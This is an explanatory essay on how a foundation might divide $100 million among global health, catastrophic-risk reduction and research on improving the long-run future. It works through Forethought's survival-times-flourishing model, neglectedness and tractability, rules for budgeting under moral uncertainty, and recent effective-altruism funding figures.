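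Poverty also makes migration weaker evidence about which lives are better, since someone may stay in a farming village only because they cannot afford the bus fare to the city. And if only comfortable people can experiment with how they live, the results will mostly show what suits people who were already comfortable.

Some forms of relief increase this freedom more than others. Malaria nets keep children alive and healthy, which they need to make any choices later, but nets alone do not give them more options. Cash lets people decide what to try, and schooling can show them ways of living they had not considered. A charity that wanted to encourage exploration might therefore choose different programmes from one that wanted to save as many lives as possible.

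Greater wealth does not always make ways of life more varied. People who escape poverty often move to similar cities, take similar jobs and watch the same programmes, and some distinctive ways of life disappear as a result. Poor communities already live in many different ways, and richer societies could learn from them now. The benefit to exploring different ways of living therefore adds only modestly to the case for relieving poverty. A child with malaria has a claim to treatment whether or not they ever try an unusual way of living.

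## How should effort be divided among the three aims?

The trustees have heard a case for each applicant, but they still have only $100 million. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* gives a model for comparing keeping humanity safe with improving its future if it survives. The model leaves out near-term benefits, so the trustees also need a way to account for the health charity's patients.

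### Surviving and flourishing

An action can do good before 2100 and good afterwards. Forethought sets aside everything before 2100, because longtermists expect it to be small by comparison. The value of the long-run future then depends on whether humanity gets through this century:

expected value = (chance of survival × value if humanity survives) + (chance of catastrophe × value after a catastrophe)

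Extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. Forethought counts as a catastrophe anything that all but guarantees a future within a thousandth of 0, so everything after the plus sign is negligible. Humanity also has to survive later centuries if its future is to be worth much. Forethought assumes that our choices today do not affect the chance of this. That chance then multiplies the value of every option by the same number, and leaving it out does not change which option is best. What remains is

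expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

where *S* is the chance of surviving this century and *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives both this century and later ones.

MacAskill illustrates the model with an *S* of 0.8 and an *F* of 0.1, which are close to his own estimates. The future is then worth 0.08. Ending all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as it could be would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as ending all the risk.

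No foundation can do any of these things, so the trustees should care more about small changes. One percentage point of *S* adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. One percentage point of *F* adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. A point of *S* is therefore worth an eighth of a point of *F*. Many grants would affect both, and the trustees can add the effects. A grant that raises *S* by half a point and *F* by a tenth of a point adds about 0.0005 + 0.0008, or 0.0013.

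To decide whether to fund the health charity, the trustees have to put back the chance of surviving later centuries, which the model leaves out. That chance reduces the value of the long-run future but not the value of treating patients now. Let *V* be the number of good lives in a best feasible future, after allowing for that chance. Suppose the security group could use the $100 million to raise *S* by one in a hundred million, as in Bostrom's calculation. This would do more good than the charity, which could save 20,000 lives, only if *V* is above 20 trillion. For the same increase in *F*, *V* has to be above 2.5 trillion. Bostrom's figure of ten million billion lives is well above both thresholds, but if the risk stays at 20% a century, only five billion of those lives remain, which is far below either.

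Forethought also assumes that *F* is positive. If it is negative, raising *S* does harm, but raising *F* is still worthwhile.

### How much room is there for improvement?

The table shows how the comparison changes across the estimates that Forethought considers reasonable, with MacAskill's example added.

| *S* | *F* | Value of a point of *F* divided by value of a point of *S* | Gain from perfect flourishing divided by gain from certain survival |
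|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

Forethought calculates the ratios in the right-hand column by comparing the gains from closing 1% of the gap between *S* and 1 with those from closing 1% of the gap between *F* and 1. In the bottom row, these gains are 0.000001 for survival and 0.009801 for flourishing. The published version lists 0.0001 and 0.9801, which are the gains from closing each gap completely, but the ratio is the same. Forethought leans towards the higher end of the range and settles on a ratio of about 100.

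These ratios are easy to over-interpret. With an *F* of 0.01, closing 1% of the gap raises *F* to 0.0199 and nearly doubles the value of the future. Closing 1% of the gap in survival reduces the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%. There is no reason to expect the two to take similar effort. Because the model multiplies *S* by *F*, increasing either by 1% of its present level is worth the same. The ratios are large because *F* has much further to rise, and the trustees would still have to find out how far their money could raise it.

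People who think catastrophe is likely also get very different ratios. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said that unless the world bans the development of superintelligence, there is about a 90% chance that a misaligned one will wipe out the biosphere this century. That implies an *S* of about 0.1. If *F* is 0.5, making survival certain would then gain nine times as much as making flourishing perfect.

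The possibility of other civilisations affects both *S* and *F*. A pandemic that killed only humans might not leave the future empty, as discussed earlier under replacement, which makes *S* higher than it seems. Forethought argues that the possibility of aliens makes *F* lower, because only the difference we make counts. Suppose our likely future is worth 10 and our best feasible future 100, but aliens would have produced 5 with the resources we take. We then add 5 out of a possible 95, so *F* is about 5% instead of 10%.

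### Which worlds would the security group save?

Multiplying *S* by *F* also hides the possibility that the two are related. If humanity comes close to destroying itself, that suggests it is badly run, and a badly run civilisation will probably also make poor use of its future.

In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. *F* is 19% in the first case and 1% in the second, for an average of 10%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if the world is well run and 38% if it is badly run, for an average of 20%. If the security group prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that it has saved a badly run world is 38 out of 40, or 95%. The expected *F* of the world it saved is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. This makes preventing catastrophes about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared, and the ratio of 36 in MacAskill's example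 rises to about 185.

This assumes that the group is equally good at removing risk in both worlds. It may do much better in a well-run world, where officials read its reports and enforce its standards. If its work removes half the risk in the well-run world and only 2% in the badly run one, the expected *F* of a world it saves is about 11%, and the penalty disappears. The trustees could therefore ask the group what kind of government its plan depends on.

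Forethought also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion, that preventing an AI takeover would tend to save worlds with unusually good prospects. Nobody knows how capable developers could make AI with a given amount of computation. If the limit is very high, AI may become dangerous sooner and more suddenly, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. Forethought finds this argument weaker than the one about badly run worlds, but accepts that this is debatable.

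### Neglect and difficulty

Spending on a large problem may still be a poor use of money if thousands of people are already working on it or if nobody can make progress. To allow for this, Forethought multiplies a problem's scale by its neglectedness and its tractability. Neglectedness is how much an extra dollar adds to the effort already under way, and tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve.

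Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this makes flourishing about 100 times as good a use of money, because of its scale. The figure could be as low as 10 or as high as 1,000 if the true values lie at opposite ends of those ranges. But Forethought concludes only that the two deserve comparable priority, and that people choosing careers should often go by which work suits them. That caution is sensible, since the guess about tractability is the least certain part of the argument. If flourishing were 10 times as neglected but 1,000 times less tractable, the two would be equally good uses of money, and if it were 10,000 times less tractable, survival would be ten times better.

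Work on future flourishing is arguably more neglected than work on avoiding catastrophe, partly because people will be more willing to pay for their own survival. Hardly anyone would pay to make sure that people put distant galaxies to good use. By contrast, the US government values preventing one death at around $10 million when it assesses policies. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Forethought expects spending to rise as the dangers become more obvious, though not to that level.

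In Tremlett's symposium, Christopher Clay objected that the $10 million figure reflects governments' wish to avoid blame, noting that they spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett added that departments use the figure to choose between modest projects and it means little when applied to everyone's death. These are good objections to the trillion-dollar figure, though people who do not want to die will probably still spend more on survival than on other galaxies.

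What counts as work on flourishing also affects how neglected it is. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), one participant pointed out that environmentalists, libertarians and nearly all other political movements want to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years, and that few people are asking what to do once very capable AI is common. The research institute's work on wellbeing would be much less neglected than work on dividing up space, because universities already employ many philosophers and psychologists.

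The main doubt about tractability is whether improvements would last without a lock-in. In the symposium, MacAskill said he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. Another difficulty is that research fields take years to develop, and Forethought concedes that work on flourishing looks better if very capable AI is at least three years away.

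MacAskill counters that we know too little about an unexplored field to be sure it is hopeless, and that its many separate projects are unlikely to all fail. He finds the history of work on AI takeover the most persuasive evidence. Early on, he was very sceptical that anyone could do much about it, and there were only a couple of organisations to join or fund, whereas now there are dozens. Similarly, people could start on small present-day versions of later problems, such as who owns the minerals in an asteroid or which values to give today's AI systems.

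This history is encouraging, but a field can gain organisations and money without solving its central problem. It is also only one case, and people are more likely to remember fields that succeeded than fields that never became tractable. The trustees could reasonably fund some projects to find out how tractable flourishing is, even if they are not yet ready to put most of their money into it.

### Could good reflection matter as much as survival?

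Arel (2025), in *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, makes a bolder claim for work like the institute's. In Arel's preliminary model, extra work on "Optimal Reflection" is about five times as valuable as extra work on AI safety. The term means the best process that humanity could realistically use to work out what to do with its future and then act on the answer. Candidates include the long reflection, good reflective governance, and "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then do it.

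Arel gives conditions under which work on preventing extinction and work on helping humanity reflect well are equally valuable. Under these conditions, humanity has a 44% chance of becoming safe from extinction and a 33% chance of reflecting well. Successful reflection makes the future ten times as valuable, the two kinds of work are equally tractable, and reflection does not raise the risk of extinction.

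These numbers fit a model very like Forethought's. Suppose a surviving future is worth 1 without good reflection and 10 with it. The average surviving future is then worth about 4 (0.33 × 10 + 0.67 × 1), so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 0.04. Good reflection adds 9 if humanity survives, which has a 44% chance, so raising the chance of good reflection by one percentage point also adds about 0.04 (0.01 × 0.44 × 9).

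Valuing reflection far more than this makes little difference. A point of reflection can never be worth more than 4/3 (0.44/0.33) times as much as a point of survival. Humanity has to survive to reflect, so anything that makes reflection more valuable also makes survival more valuable.

The result depends more on the other assumptions. If good reflection only doubles the value of the future, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth a third as much as raising the probability of survival by one point. If good reflection increases that value tenfold, as originally assumed, but survival is 80% likely and good reflection only 5% likely, a one-point increase in the probability of good reflection is worth about five times as much as the same increase for survival.

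Arel thinks the deciding factor is how neglected reflection is. Arel very roughly estimates that 1,200 people work on AI safety and at most 100 on reflection. The easiest projects in reflection may therefore still be available, and trying some would show how tractable the field is. But a field can also be small because nobody knows what to do in it. Arel accepts that AI safety researchers already have realistic proposals to show governments, whereas advocates of reflection would first have to design some. Arel therefore proposes beginning with research on how to start a modest reflection process that could grow into a fuller one.

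The essay is a draft for reviewers, and Arel does not yet endorse any of its conclusions. The only response posted below it was an automatic summary. During the debate the essay was written for, Tremlett was asked about giving superintelligent systems the goal of working out which goals to pursue, and doubted that developers could reliably give such systems any values. If Tremlett is right, reflection by AI depends on solving much of the alignment problem first, and money for AI safety would help with both.

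### Dividing a budget when the trustees disagree

The models above assume that people agree on how to count value, but the trustees may disagree, or each may be unsure. Suppose they take three moral views seriously. The table shows their credence in each view and invented scores for how much good $1 million would do.

| View | Credence | Health charity | Security group | Research institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
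| Present people first | 50% | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Survival first | 30% | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Better futures first | 20% | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Average, weighted by credence | | 5.5 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

If the trustees maximise expected choiceworthiness, they should give all their money to the security group. They have only 30% credence in the view that ranks it highest, but the other two views both rank it second. If they followed the view they found most likely, they would give everything to the charity.

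Both answers assume that the hundredth million dollars does as much good as the first. In practice, a group hires the best people and starts the best projects first, so later money does less good. Suppose each applicant can use its first $40 million fully, and every dollar after that does half as much good. The expected-choiceworthiness rule then gives $40 million to the security group, $40 million to the charity and the last $20 million to the institute, whose score of 3.4 is now higher than the security group's halved score of 2.9.

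Other rules can split the money even when returns do not shrink. A reader commenting on Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026) listed several from a tool by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The tool models a "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. Under a rule called "Moral Marketplace", each delegate gets an equal share of the budget and spends it independently. The charity would then get $50 million, the security group $30 million and the institute $20 million.

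Separate budgets avoid the need to compare amounts of value across moral views. Suppose the trustees decide that everything on the "better futures first" view matters ten times as much as they had thought. Even with shrinking returns, maximising expected choiceworthiness would give the institute $60 million, the security group $40 million and the charity nothing. The separate budgets would stay the same, because each delegate uses only one set of scores.

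The drawback of separate budgets is waste. The charity gets another $10 million after it has used its first $40 million, although the security group could still make full use of that money. Giving the charity $43 million, the security group $40 million and the institute $17 million is better on all three views. The "present people first" delegates lose some money for the charity, but they also value the security group's work, and the cut to the institute makes up the rest.

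Delegates who can bargain might find this deal, but the outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Robi Rahman, another reader of the thread, objected that a majority would have no reason to offer anyone else a share. "Present people first" has half the delegates in this example, and with one more it could take the whole budget. Rahman then suggested picking one delegate at random and carrying out that delegate's choice. Even the largest party would then risk getting nothing it wanted, giving it a reason to compromise. With the scores above, the delegates for all three views would prefer a 40–40–20 split to the lottery.

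| Rule | Health charity | Security group | Research institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most likely view | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| Highest expected choiceworthiness, constant returns | $0 | $100m | $0 |
| Highest expected choiceworthiness, shrinking returns | $40m | $40m | $20m |
| Separate budgets | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| One possible bargain in a moral parliament | $43m | $40m | $17m |
| Best result for the least satisfied view | $31.6m | $36.8m | $31.6m |

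The rule in the bottom row ignores credence. Rahman called it "nonsensically stupid" because anyone could capture the budget by inventing a very unlikely theory with extreme demands, such as a shrimp god who tortures people unless they fund shrimp welfare. This objection is strong unless the trustees first exclude theories they find too improbable.

A $1,000 gift, unlike the foundation's giving, is too small to noticeably reduce the value of the next gift. Rahman argues that small donors should therefore choose a single cause, even if they think all donors together should support several. This follows if they maximise expected choiceworthiness, but a donor who prefers separate budgets could still split the $1,000.

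### What if some opportunities are about to close?

Suppose the trustees can spend $50 million this year and $50 million next year, but the security group can use the money only this year, because governments are negotiating a treaty on dangerous pathogens. The trustees could give the security group its $40 million and the charity $10 million this year, then give the charity another $30 million and the institute $20 million next year. The deadline changes the order of the grants but not each group's total. With separate budgets, the "survival first" delegates would have only $15 million this year and would have to borrow from the others to meet the deadline.

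A deadline can also make a project less valuable. If people will make irreversible decisions about AI in three years, most of the institute's twenty-year programme will come too late. Suppose the part it can finish in time is worth a quarter as much as the full programme. On the expected-choiceworthiness rule, the institute's $20 million should then go to the security group. If the trustees are unsure when the decisions will come, the institute should keep its grant only if there is at least an 80% chance that they will come after the programme ends. The institute could improve its case by offering a three-year project on the questions that AI developers will face first.

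But planning only for an early deadline is also risky. In Tremlett's thread, Ord argued that people trying to do the most good should hedge against AI arriving early, when they are least prepared, but that their current choices look more like a full bet on early arrival. Even if their median forecast is right, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives later, and he thinks too little work prepares for that. The trustees could follow this advice by giving the institute one grant for quick results and a smaller one for slow research.

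### How have people divided their effort?

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held an *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Readers used a slider to show how far they agreed that extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The organisers asked them to consider where one more talented person or funder, with no preference between the two, would be most useful. Arel reports that the mean and median votes barely favoured increasing the value of the future.

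The voters chose to join a debate on a forum for people already interested in such questions, so their votes don't represent public opinion. They also disagreed about what the statement meant. A footnote in Tremlett's discussion thread defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. On that reading, if AI killed everyone and built its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction, and preventing it would count as improving the future. One voter ignored the footnote because it changed the meaning so much. Two people who both wanted to put all their effort into preventing an AI takeover could therefore have voted at opposite ends of the slider.

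Several voters thought improving the future might well be more important but doubted that anyone knew how to do it. Tremlett shared this doubt, and was also uneasy about shaping the future in more detail, since visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago often look bad today. Others voted the opposite way because they weren't convinced the future would be good. One participant in the debate week thought the question had little practical use, because few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims.

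80,000 Hours has to choose because it publishes a ranking of the most pressing problems. AI systems that seek power against human interests come first, followed by people using AI to seize power, then catastrophic pandemics. Several newer concerns about AI come next, including the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space. War between great powers, factory farming and wild animal suffering rank lower, but above cheaply preventable diseases and climate change.

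The ranking depends heavily on values. 80,000 Hours says that global health might come first for someone who did not expect AI to transform the world, gave no special weight to future generations or catastrophic risks, preferred well-tested projects, and did not think animals matter morally. But someone who cared only about people alive today might still put AI and pandemics first if they expected transformative AI by 2030. 80,000 Hours does not want everyone to work on its top problem, because returns shrink as more people join and because a person may do 100 times as much good in a job that suits them better.

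80,000 Hours no longer includes research on which problems matter most in its list of pressing problems. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explained that such "meta" work was hard to compare with the problems it is meant to help solve, but that it is still very important. 80,000 Hours also added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. This is not fully independent support for Forethought's concern with how well the future goes, because 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the new ranking, according to Forethought's *Donate* page.

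Funders have put large sums into both AI safety and present needs. The table combines figures from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) and Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety in the bulletin.

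| Funder and purpose | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | About $400 million | About $1 billion expected |
| Eleven AI safety funders, including Coefficient Giving | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion expected |
| GiveWell, programmes to save and improve lives | $418 million | Over $400 million by mid-year, possibly $1 billion in total |
| Coefficient Giving, people and farm animals | Over $400 million | Significant growth planned |

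The rows overlap, partly because Coefficient Giving also pays for some of GiveWell's grants. Many of the AI safety figures are best guesses. Records of past spending are also incomplete. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* said that Coefficient Giving's public database might omit up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare, so it is not choosing between present and future people in the way the foundation has to. It prefers to fund organisations now because they need time to hire and expand, which makes money today worth more to them than money in two years.

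Some funders have also tried dividing budgets in ways that resemble the rules above. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, had three tracks in 2025, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, an applicant's total was the sum of the tracks' recommendations plus an amount based on an average recommender. Even so, *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* estimates that about 86% of the fund's $34 million went to AI. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* reports that Rethink Priorities has started a fund that pools donations and spreads them across global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

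None of these breakdowns has a category for finding out what makes lives go well. The Global Flourishing Study cost $43.4 million, about a tenth of what GiveWell granted in 2025, though the study will follow people for five years. Governments and universities also pay for a good deal of philosophy and psychology, which these totals leave out.

Other donors' choices affect what the trustees should do. In the worked example, suppose others have already given the security group the first $40 million it can use fully. On the expected-choiceworthiness rule, the trustees should then give $40 million to the charity, $40 million to the institute and only $20 million to the security group. The institute's share doubles, but only if it has $40 million worth of good projects. Forethought says that work on better futures is still so undeveloped that it is often hard to contribute, and that the most important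 task for now is to make the field more tractable. The trustees might therefore give the institute a smaller grant first and decide on the rest after seeing what it achieves.
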